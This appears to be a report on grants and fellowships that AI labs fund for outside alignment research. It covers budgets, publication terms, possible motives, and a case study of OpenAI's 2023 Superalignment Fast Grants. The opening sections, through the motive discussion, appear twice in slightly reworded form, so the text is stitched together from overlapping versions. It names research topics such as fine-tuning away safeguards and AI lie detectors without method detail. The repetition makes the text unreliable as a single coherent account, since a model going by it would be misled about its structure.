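# Grants and fellowships that frontier AI labs fund for outside alignment research

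## What these programs are and what companies might gain from them

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ staff to study how to make those models safe. Several also support people outside the company who do the same kind of work, through research grants, fellowships, free use of the company's products, or contributions to a fund that someone else runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run or back at least one such program, and most of these programs have started since late 2023.

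These programs fund work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because future systems may be too capable for people to check. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a grant program, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether that code is safe to run. Current training methods rely heavily on people judging a model's output, so they may stop working once people can no longer judge it.

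### Why outsiders need money, compute and access

Some alignment research needs only pen and paper, but much of it is experimental. A researcher might train a model to have a known flaw and then test whether some method can find it, or measure how much further training it takes to remove a model's built-in safeguards. Both experiments need a lot of compute, meaning time on specialised chips.

Judging by funders' budgets, a full-time experimenter needs roughly as much for compute as for living costs, and sometimes more. The $150,000 fellowship OpenAI offered graduate students in 2023 was half for living costs and half for compute and research expenses. Anthropic offered the fellows starting in May and July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus roughly $15,000 a month for compute. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists $2,000 a week for compute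 and a $1,250 weekly stipend at MATS, an independent mentoring program in Berkeley and London. Small sums help as well. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, by BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, reports 77 grants averaging around $650, most of them for compute or for use of commercial models.

Outside researchers also have limited access to the best models. Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models (the learned numbers that make up a model) private and sell access through an API, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. A researcher with API credits can test how such a model behaves but cannot examine its internals. Researchers can examine the internals of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these are usually less capable than the best private ones.

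The company programs close only part of this gap. Anthropic tells its fellows that they will mainly use open models and public APIs. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship, it promised API credits but ruled out access to internal systems. Fellows mainly gain the time of the companies' researchers, which they could not buy elsewhere.

Philanthropy also funds outside alignment research. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, four times the total budget of OpenAI's 2023 program.

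### The forms of support

A project grant pays for a piece of research, and the money usually goes to a university or nonprofit. OpenAI's 2023 grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants could choose their own topics, but they knew which research directions the company favoured. Once funded, the grantee normally runs the project, supervises the people on it and publishes as any academic would. Individual awards can carry extra conditions. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call issued jointly by Google DeepMind and four other funders, grantees typically keep the intellectual property, but the funder of each project may add limitations to the award documents.

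A fellowship supports a named person for a fixed period, and the company is much more involved in the work than with a grant. In Anthropic's four-month program, its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor who proposed it, who also supervises them. Fellows have a real choice, but only among projects that Anthropic proposes based on its own research priorities. Publication is the normal goal. Anthropic aims for a public output such as a paper, and OpenAI expects its safety fellows to finish with a paper, benchmark or dataset.

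Some programs called fellowships are really jobs. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month contracts, worth $100,000 to $167,000, for scholars who build tests and training material to improve Anthropic's model Claude. Because these scholars work for Anthropic on its own product, this report does not count their fellowships as external programs.

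A pooled fund takes money from several donors and picks grantees through one shared process. The largest example is *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute runs the fund with an expert advisory board, and its alignment team helps grantees shape their projects. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services supplied compute at the launch in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI later gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total that the institute reports.

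A company that pays into such a fund normally has no contract with the researchers the fund supports, so it has no direct way to steer their topics, supervise their work or delay their papers. The separation isn't always complete. Transformer noted that the Alignment Project's advisory board included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

### Credits as support: the Thinking Machines offer

In-kind support is help other than cash. An unusually well-documented example is a grant that Thinking Machines Lab launched in August 2026. The company offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to support safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the company, which Singh (2026) groups with a wave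 of young research-heavy start-ups in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

The company listed topics it found promising and invited proposals on others. One is whether safeguards can withstand an attacker who fine-tunes a model to remove them. Another is why training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes makes it behave badly more broadly. A third is how to estimate the most harm a model could enable once anyone can download it. All of these involve repeated fine-tuning, so the credits suit the research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* asked only for a one-page summary and CVs by 25 September, promised a review within a week, and offered up to six months of model access with scheduled check-ins.

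Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) gives the company sole discretion over who receives a grant. Grantees may use their credits only for the project they proposed, and unused credits expire after twelve months. The company claims no ownership of the results but takes a permanent licence to use them for any lawful purpose, including training its own products. It may also use grantees' names in its marketing.

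The most important clause covers publishing. The company encourages grantees to publish under an open licence, but they must submit a copy and wait for written approval before publishing anything that uses or builds on company materials or mentions the company. "Company materials" include components of its services, and the grant consists of credits for one of those services, so a cautious grantee would probably assume that the clause covers most of what the grant pays for. A separately negotiated agreement can override these terms, and nothing suggests that the company has refused anyone. Even so, an ordinary project grant would not normally give a funder the power to block publication.

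Credits also can't be used to pay salaries, so they only help people who already have one, and the company will not cover university overheads. The $50,000 is calculated at Tinker's list price, and the credits presumably cost the company less to supply.

These grants also bring in users. Thinking Machines Lab earlier launched *Tinker* grants for research and teaching, which offered $250 in credits per student and research awards from $5,000. Its stated aim was to make Tinker as easy as possible for academics to use. Granted AI, a grant directory, reproduces a 2026 call in which the company offered $100,000 in cash plus $25,000 in credits for research on real-time interaction between people and models, an area close to its own product work. Safety researchers, by contrast, got only credits. This difference is only a hint about the company's priorities, since it rests on two calls from one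 young company.

### The programs at a glance

The table lists the main programs. Google DeepMind announced the joint call mentioned above in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). The call covers the risks that arise when many AI agents from different organisations interact. The AI Safety Fund, the older of the two pooled funds, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. The forum named Meridian Prime as the fund's independent administrator in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

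| Program | Start | Stated size | Who selects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Independent administrator (first round) | First round of grants announced |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | Closed |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Early 2025 | More than 200 fellows so far | Anthropic | Running; next cohort January 2027 |
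| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute | Closed; repeat in 2026 "unlikely" |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Announced April 2026 | No figure given | OpenAI | Pilot, September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Google DeepMind joint call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | The funders jointly; Schmidt Sciences runs the call | Closed to applicants in August; awards due autumn 2026 |
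| Thinking Machines safety grants | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits each | Thinking Machines | Closed to applicants in September |

### Three readings of the motive

OpenAI said it contributed to the Alignment Project because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and because it wanted to back approaches people could pursue outside frontier labs. That may well be sincere, but a company with different aims could say the same thing. How a company designs a program and what it does after the launch are better evidence of its aims.

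One reading is recruiting. Good alignment researchers are scarce, and a few interviews are a poor way to find out whether someone can do research, whereas several months of joint work is a very good one. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, connects the growth of lab fellowships with competition for a small pool of people. If recruiting is the main motive, the following should hold:

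- The company's own staff act as mentors.
- Projects work like a job trial, on questions the company's teams already care about.
- A large share of participants later take jobs at the company. (This share is the program's conversion rate.)

If a company hires a large share of its fellows, that suggests the program serves as recruitment but doesn't prove it. Some of those people would have joined the company anyway, and a program can lead to hires that nobody planned. OpenAI says its Safety Fellowship is partly meant to develop "the next generation of talent", but doesn't specify whether it means talent for OpenAI or for the field.

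The second reading is reputation. A lab under criticism for neglecting safety can point to the outsiders it funds. Most of the publicity comes on launch day, and a careful account of what the money achieved two years later earns very little. So if reputation is the main motive:

- The company announces the program prominently, probably with a large round number.
- It publishes little afterwards about who received the money or what they found.

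The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) provides the best-known evidence for this reading. OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. I am wary of relying on the timing.

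## What these programs are and what companies might gain from them

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ staff to study how to make those models safe. Several also support outside researchers doing the same kind of work, through research grants, fellowships, free use of the company's products, or contributions to a fund that someone else runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each run or back at least one such program, and most of these programs have started since late 2023.

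These programs fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because future systems may be too capable for people to check. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which announced a $10 million grant program in 2023, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether that code is safe to run. Current training methods rely heavily on people judging a model's output, so they may stop working once people can no longer judge it.

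### Why outsiders need money, compute and access

Some alignment research needs only pen and paper, but much of it is experimental. A researcher might train a model to have a known flaw and then test whether some method can find it, or measure how much further training it takes to remove a model's built-in safeguards. Both experiments need compute, meaning time on specialised chips.

Funders' budgets suggest that a researcher running experiments full-time needs roughly as much money for compute as for living costs, and sometimes more. OpenAI's 2023 fellowship for graduate students offered $75,000 to live on and $75,000 for compute and research expenses. Anthropic offered the fellows starting in May and July 2026 a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus roughly $15,000 a month for compute. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a stipend of $1,250 a week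 and a compute budget of $2,000 a week at MATS, an independent mentoring program in Berkeley and London. Small grants also help. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, reported in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that it had made 77 grants averaging around $650, most of them for compute or for use of commercial models.

Outside researchers also have limited access to the best models. Most frontier labs keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of their best models private and sell use of the models through an API, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. A researcher with API credits can test how such a model behaves but cannot study its internal workings. Researchers can do both with open-weight models, which anyone can download, but these are usually less capable than the best private ones.

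The company programs close only part of this gap. Anthropic tells its fellows that they will mainly use open models and public APIs. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship, it promised API credits but ruled out access to internal systems. The main thing fellows get from these companies that they could not buy elsewhere is the time of the companies' researchers.

Philanthropies also fund outside alignment research. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months, four times the budget of OpenAI's 2023 program.

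### The forms of support

A project grant pays for a piece of research, and the money usually goes to a university or nonprofit. OpenAI's 2023 grants ran from $100,000 to $2 million. The company named the research directions it favoured but left room for others, so applicants chose their own topics with a strong indication of what would be funded. The grantee then normally runs the project, supervises the people on it and publishes as any academic would. Individual awards can carry extra conditions. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 joint call with Google DeepMind and other funders, grantees typically keep the intellectual property, but the funder of each project may add its own limitations to the award documents.

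Companies are much more closely involved in the work with fellowships, which support a named person for a fixed period. In Anthropic's four-month program, its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with a mentor, who supervises the work. Fellows have a real choice, but only among projects that Anthropic bases on its own research priorities. Fellowships normally aim for publication. Anthropic aims for a public output such as a paper, and OpenAI expects its safety fellows to finish with a paper, benchmark or dataset.

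The word "fellowship" also covers some jobs. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month contracts, worth $100,000 to $167,000, for scholars who build tests and training material to improve Anthropic's model Claude. These scholars work for Anthropic on its own product, so their fellowships are not among the external programs this report covers.

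A pooled fund takes money from several donors and picks grantees through one shared process. The larger of the two main examples is the fund described in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the fund with an expert advisory board, and its alignment team helps grantees shape their projects. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services supplied compute at the launch in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI later gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total reported by the institute.

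A company that pays into such a fund normally has no contract with the researchers it supports, so it has no direct way to steer the topic, supervise the work or delay a paper. The separation isn't always complete, though. Transformer noted that the Alignment Project's advisory board included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

### Credits as support: the Thinking Machines offer

In-kind support is help other than cash. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched a program of this kind in August 2026 and published its full terms. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) groups the company with a wave of young, research-heavy start-ups. Its product Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking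 Machines Lab, 2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models.

In *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab listed topics it found promising and invited proposals on others. The listed topics included whether safeguards can survive an attacker who fine-tunes a model to remove them, and why training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes makes it behave badly in general. Questions like these require repeated fine-tuning, so the credits suit the research. Applicants needed to send only a one-page summary and CVs by 25 September. The company promised a review within a week and offered up to six months of model access with scheduled check-ins.

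Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) gives the company sole discretion over who receives grants. Grantees may spend the credits only on the project they proposed, and unused credits expire after twelve months. The company claims no ownership of the results but takes a permanent licence to use them for any legal purpose, including training its own products. It may also use grantees' names in its marketing.

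The publishing clause deserves the most attention because it lets the company block some papers, a power that funders of ordinary academic grants don't usually hold. The company encourages publication under an open licence, but grantees must submit a copy and wait for written approval before publishing anything that uses or builds on company materials, or that mentions the company. "Company materials" include components of its services. Since the grant consists of credits for one of those services, a cautious grantee would probably assume that the clause covers most of what the grant pays for. The company might never use the clause to stop a paper, and a separately negotiated agreement can override it.

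Credits cannot be used to pay a salary, so they mainly help people who already have one, and the company will not cover university overheads. The $50,000 in credits is valued at Tinker's current prices, and supplying them presumably costs the company less.

Credits also bring in users. In an earlier announcement, *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab offered $250 in credits per student and research awards from $5,000, with the stated aim of making the service easy for students and scholars to use. Granted AI, a grant directory, reproduces a 2026 call in which the company offered $100,000 in cash plus $25,000 in credits for research on real-time interaction between people and models, an area close to its own product work. Safety researchers got only credits. This comparison rests on two calls from one young company, so it is only a hint about priorities.

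### The programs at a glance

The Google DeepMind row in the table is the joint call with four other funders. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the call covers the risks that arise when many AI agents from different organisations interact. The AI Safety Fund, the older of the two pooled funds, gets its money from AI developers and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, supports the fund. The forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* named Meridian Prime as the fund's independent administrator.

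| Program | Start | Stated size | Who selects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Independent administrator (first round) | First round of grants announced |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | Closed |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Early 2025 | More than 200 fellows so far | Anthropic | Running; next cohort January 2027 |
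| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute | Closed; similar program in 2026 "unlikely" |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Announced April 2026 | No figure given | OpenAI | Pilot, September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Google DeepMind joint call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | The funders jointly; Schmidt Sciences runs the call | Applications closed in August; awards due autumn 2026 |
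| Thinking Machines safety grants | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits each | Thinking Machines | Applications closed in September |

### Three readings of the motive

How a company designs a program and what it does after the launch are better evidence of its aims than the reasons it gives. OpenAI said it contributed to the Alignment Project because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe for everyone, and because it wanted to back approaches people could pursue outside frontier labs. That may well be sincere, but a company with different aims could say the same.

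One reading is recruiting. Good alignment researchers are scarce, and a few interviews are a poor way to find out whether someone can do research. Several months of joint work is a much better one. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, connects the growth of lab fellowships with competition for a small pool of people. If recruiting is the main motive, we should observe that:

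- the company's own staff act as mentors;
- projects work like a job trial, on questions the company's teams already care about;
- a large share of participants later take jobs at the company (the program's conversion rate).

If many fellows later join the company that funded them, that suggests the program helps the company recruit, but it doesn't prove it, because some of them would have joined anyway. OpenAI says its Safety Fellowship is partly meant to develop "the next generation of talent", but doesn't specify whether it means talent for OpenAI or for the field.

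Another reading is reputation. A lab under criticism for neglecting safety can point to the outsiders it funds. Most of the publicity comes on launch day, and a careful account two years later of what the money achieved earns very little. So if reputation is the main motive:

- the company announces the program prominently, probably with a large round number;
- it publishes little afterwards about who received the money or what they found.

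According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The article itself can hardly have caused the program, since fixed dates, mentors and office space take a while to arrange. But the reporters had approached OpenAI before publication, so the company knew that something was coming. The timing is consistent with a reputational motive but is weak evidence of how much that motive mattered. A lack of later reports about a program is also ambiguous. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the Fast Grants in May 2024, about five months after launching them, and reports tend not to get written when the people who would write them have left.

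The last reading is that the company wants the research done. In that case we should observe:

- people outside the company choosing the grantees;
- researchers free to pick their own topics;
- money that lasts several years, long enough to hire a doctoral student;
- published results, including ones the company would not have chosen.

The joint call that includes Google DeepMind has some of these features. Its funders ask whether commercial interests would be unlikely to solve the problem, which is a fair test of whether a grant adds anything. Projects last one or two years, but Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that runs the call, funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones.

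Published papers fit all three readings, since a paper is also a work sample for recruiters and good publicity for the company. Company mentors fit both recruiting and a sincere wish for good research, because a lab's own staff may know best which questions matter. Outside selection and firm multi-year funding are stronger evidence of that wish, because a company that mainly wants to hire people or attract attention gains little from giving up control of who gets funded, or from paying long after the announcement.

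A company can have several of these motives at once. The alignment researcher who proposes a fellowship may want the results, the manager who approves it may want the hires, and the communications staff may pick the launch date. The motive also doesn't determine whether the work is good. A reliable method for detecting a hidden flaw in a model works just as well if the company paid for the fellowship to fill vacancies. Motive matters more for guessing what would end a program. A hiring freeze could end one meant for recruiting, and a company has little reason to continue one that exists for publicity once the news coverage stops.

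## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023 and took applications until 18 February 2024. The company dissolved the team that ran them three months after the deadline. This makes the program a good case study of what happens to outside grants when the people who wanted them leave.

### The team behind the grants

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's term for aligning systems much smarter than people. The team's goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which the company could then run on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike said he expected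 machine learning in general to get very good at designing and running experiments automatically. He said his team's job would be to automate the bigger judgements, such as which experiments are worth running.

OpenAI promised the team computing power at its launch. ETCentric's *OpenAI Launches a Task Force to Control Superintelligent AI* reported that the team would have access to 20% of OpenAI's compute and would try to solve the problem within four years. The Next Web describes the pledge as 20% of the company's compute over four years. Neither account specifies whether OpenAI meant 20% of a fixed stock of compute or 20% of its total as that grew, and the difference is large for a company whose compute was growing quickly. They also don't establish how much the team actually received.

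The grants followed five months later. OpenAI said it especially wanted to bring new people into the field, where it saw "lots of low-hanging fruit", and it did not require applicants to have alignment experience.

### The research OpenAI wanted

The first three research directions OpenAI listed all concern how to supervise a system that is more capable than its supervisor.

Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of what a strong model learns from a weak teacher. People will be weak teachers of superhuman models, but nobody can study this directly before such models exist, so the team used a less capable model in place of the human. Researchers train the weak model on a task and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then train a stronger model on those labels and test it against the correct answers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get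 80% if trained on perfect labels. If the strong model gets 70% after training on the weak model's labels, it has closed half the gap, presumably by using what it had already learned.

OpenAI thought this setup captured some of the real difficulty, but noted that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weaker ones. Encouraging results now could therefore fail to carry over to humans supervising future models.

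Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. OpenAI asked whether researchers could use it to build a lie detector for AI. Such a tool might look for signs inside the model that it represents a statement as false, and compare them with the model's answer. This would be useful when a human can't check the answer directly.

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge the work of other AI. For example, OpenAI's own *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes models that act as critics by pointing out bugs. A person who could never review a huge program alone might still be able to judge whether a particular criticism of it is right. But the critic may be unreliable too, so the method helps only if checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault.

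Applicants could also propose work on subjects such as honesty, defences against deliberate attacks, and whether the reasoning a model writes out matches how it reached its answer. Academics could do most of this work at a university, using open-weight models for interpretability.

### The terms

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The one-year student fellowship provided $150,000, half of it for compute. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the compute money directly to the students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

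OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, or by about 17 March 2024. It then aimed to finish its checks, sign an agreement and transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval. It capped university overheads at 10% of direct costs, which left at least about 91% of a university grant for research. American research universities usually charge far higher overheads on federal grants.

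OpenAI also said that it would generally treat university funding as a "gift", the term universities use for money without contractual deliverables. This gives the donor little power to direct the work. OpenAI still expected grantees to send a brief email every quarter, submit a write-up at the end and make their results public. These reporting rules did not require OpenAI's approval before publication, although individual agreements could differ. By comparison, Thinking Machines Lab's later credit grants had a clause requiring approval for some papers.

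Some larger grants could run for several years, with annual payments after what OpenAI called a lightweight review of progress, so the company could stop paying only once a year.

OpenAI planned to put the winners in a shared Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and to arrange office hours. This support was much looser than the supervision in Anthropic's fellowship.

### Who paid

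OpenAI announced the $10 million in grants "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, without giving his share. According to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report, Schmidt supplied "a portion". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the program at OpenAI, wrote that he was "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support". An unsourced claim online was that Schmidt gave half or more, but no public statement from OpenAI or Schmidt appears to confirm it.

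Tax records make the claim more plausible. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, paid at least a large part of the grants. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that it received $1,611 in contributions in 2022, $5,023,159 in 2023, the year OpenAI announced the grants, and $4,433 in 2024. A gift of about $5 million from Schmidt would explain the 2023 jump very well.

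On the same return, charities have to report how much of their support over five years came from large donors, excluding governments and other publicly supported charities. OpenAI entered zero. If Schmidt or a private foundation of his had given $5 million directly, most of it should have been included in that figure, but money that reached OpenAI through another public charity would not have been. The return is therefore compatible with Schmidt paying half, perhaps indirectly, but no donor is named on it and I wouldn't treat the matter as settled.

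Part of the $10 million came from an earlier plan to award prizes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk recorded in the week of the launch, Collin Burns of the Superalignment team mentioned more than $2 million in planned prizes. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. This was probably better for researchers, because they could get funding to do the work instead of a prize after finishing it.

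### Who received the money

The University of Virginia reported that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or a little under 2%. If every applicant had asked for only the $100,000 minimum, the requests would have totaled $270 million. Many people were clearly willing to work on alignment for grants of this size. It is unclear how many of the 2,650 rejected proposals were good, especially as the program invited newcomers.

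OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of the winners. The best substitute is Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a fundraising directory page that reproduces grants from the tax filings of OpenAI's nonprofit. It lists 14 "Superalignment Research Grants" to 13 institutions.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
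| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $170,000 and $102,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
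| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

These grants total $4,927,000. They were almost certainly paid in 2024, though Kindora lists them under 2025. All of Kindora's 2025 entries, including grants for other purposes, add up to exactly $7,610,333, the total OpenAI reported paying in 2024. Superalignment grants made up about 65% of the nonprofit's giving in 2024.

The median payment was $215,000, and none came close to the $2 million ceiling. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the money. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is the only recipient on the list that isn't a university or research institute. The list includes no individuals or foreign organisations, which may be why it looks rather conventional for a program that advertised itself to individuals and newcomers. OpenAI stated on the return that it had made no grants above $5,000 to individuals in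 the United States, or to organisations or individuals abroad. The award to the University of Oxford and any fellowships paid directly to students must therefore have come from somewhere else.

That leaves 36 of the 50 funded proposals, and about $5.1 million of the $10 million, without a public record of payment. Most of the missing awards may have been student fellowships, since 36 fellowships at $150,000 would cost $5.4 million. This is a guess, and it assumes that the 50 proposals include fellowships. Some of the listed payments may also be first instalments of larger grants, and Schmidt could have paid some recipients directly. OpenAI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so its 2025 return, which might show later instalments, may appear around November 2026.

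The nonprofit received just over $5 million in contributions in 2023 and paid out just under $5 million in Superalignment grants in 2024, so outside donations could have covered every grant in the table. It could also have paid for them from its net assets, which were about $21 million at the start of 2024. The return doesn't show which donations, if any, funded which grants.

### What the grantees worked on

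Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, received $200,000 to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data. This is close to the weak-to-strong problem, since a human supervising a superhuman model would produce that kind of data. Meng also planned to compare training data written by people with data generated by AI, and to ask how training should change as human knowledge changes. Better ways of learning from poor data would make models more capable as well as safer, which is a common difficulty with this direction of research. The university described the project's aim partly in those terms.

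The Oxford project was on interpretability. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the grant would fund the research agenda of Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student whose ideas formed the core of the proposal. Philip Torr, a research chair in computer vision and machine learning, led the project and was to supervise Venhoff with Christian Schroeder de Witt. Funding a student's own research agenda under senior academics was close to what OpenAI had said it wanted. The university did not give the amount of the grant.

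Both descriptions are of plans, and the results are much harder to find. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) is one paper that names the program. In its acknowledgements, one author, identified only by the initials RS, thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant and Stanford Data Science for other support. Co-authors thank many other funders, including Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation.

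The paper is weak evidence of what the grants achieved. It isn't closely related to the three directions OpenAI prioritized, and the grant supported one person among many. It came out in July 2024, only a few months after OpenAI was due to choose its grantees, so much of the work was probably already under way. It does suggest that at least one recipient was free to spend time on a related subject. With 50 funded proposals there are surely other papers, but no public source seems to connect them to the grants, so it isn't possible to say which results were useful or what later researchers built on them.

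OpenAI is in a better position to know because it asked every grantee for a final write-up. It should have the results on file, and publishing a list of titles would take almost no effort.

### After the team closed

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team about ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. OpenAI later closed other teams with related duties, including the one that The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor.

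On OpenAI's timetable, the first payments would have gone out by about mid-April, a few weeks before the team closed. The universities announced their grants much later. A copy of Virginia's press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), is dated 18 September and says that Meng would begin the project soon. Oxford announced its grant on 13 November. University press offices can be slow, so we can't tell from these dates when the money arrived, but the announcements make it unlikely that OpenAI withdrew either award when the team closed.

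The tax return provides firmer evidence, showing that OpenAI's nonprofit paid the 14 grants in the table during 2024. The program therefore delivered roughly half of the announced sum despite the closure. Public records do not show whether the nonprofit paid the other awards in full, or whether annual payments on any multi-year grants continued.

A gift is hard to take back once a university has it, which probably protected the grantees. The parts of the program that relied on OpenAI's staff were more vulnerable. Office hours and a shared Slack workspace are much less useful if the OpenAI researchers involved have left, and a lightweight annual review needs someone who is still interested in the results. It is unknown whether OpenAI kept these up.

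OpenAI had also written that it hoped to continue the student fellowship "if this goes well". It isn't clear whether the company ever offered a second round. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a new program and a pilot, which suggests that it wasn't a continuation of the student fellowship.

### How well the three motives fit

Recruiting is the weakest explanation for the grants. OpenAI's researchers did not supervise the grantees, and professors with their own labs are not obvious job candidates. The student fellowship looks more like recruiting, because it put promising people in regular contact with OpenAI's staff while they were deciding on a career. The company also got to read 2,700 research plans, which would have been useful for hiring. But there is no public record of whether any grantees later joined OpenAI, and the share who did can't be calculated without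 a complete list of names.

Reputation is a more plausible motive. The announcement featured a large, round figure of $10 million, and the press gave OpenAI most of the credit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* describes the money as OpenAI's offer and mentions Schmidt only in an embedded post from the company. OpenAI also appears to have published no accounting of the grants afterwards, although the team's closure may explain that. But OpenAI also asked for quarterly updates, capped overheads and argued about who should control a student's compute budget, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do.

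Those details are the best evidence that the people who designed the program wanted the research done. They made the money easy to get, left grantees free to run their own projects, and asked for public results. But OpenAI chose the grantees itself and guaranteed the fellowship for only one year, much less time than a doctorate takes. The Superalignment team's position within the company helps explain both choices. The team believed superintelligence could arrive within ten years, so it had good reason to pick projects itself and move fast, but it could not commit OpenAI to a second round.

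## The Anthropic Fellows Program, 2025 to 2026

Jan Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Later that year Anthropic launched its own program for outside researchers and placed an endorsement from him above the announcement. Leike and Collin Burns, who were both on OpenAI's Superalignment team, are on Anthropic's list of potential mentors for 2026.

Anthropic's fellows work under the company's own researchers, whereas OpenAI's Fast Grants mostly left professors to run their own projects.

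### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

The Anthropic Fellows Program formally launched in December 2024, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). In the year before the launch, Anthropic's researchers worked informally with outside collaborators and completed about a dozen projects. Anthropic said that top venues had published many of them.

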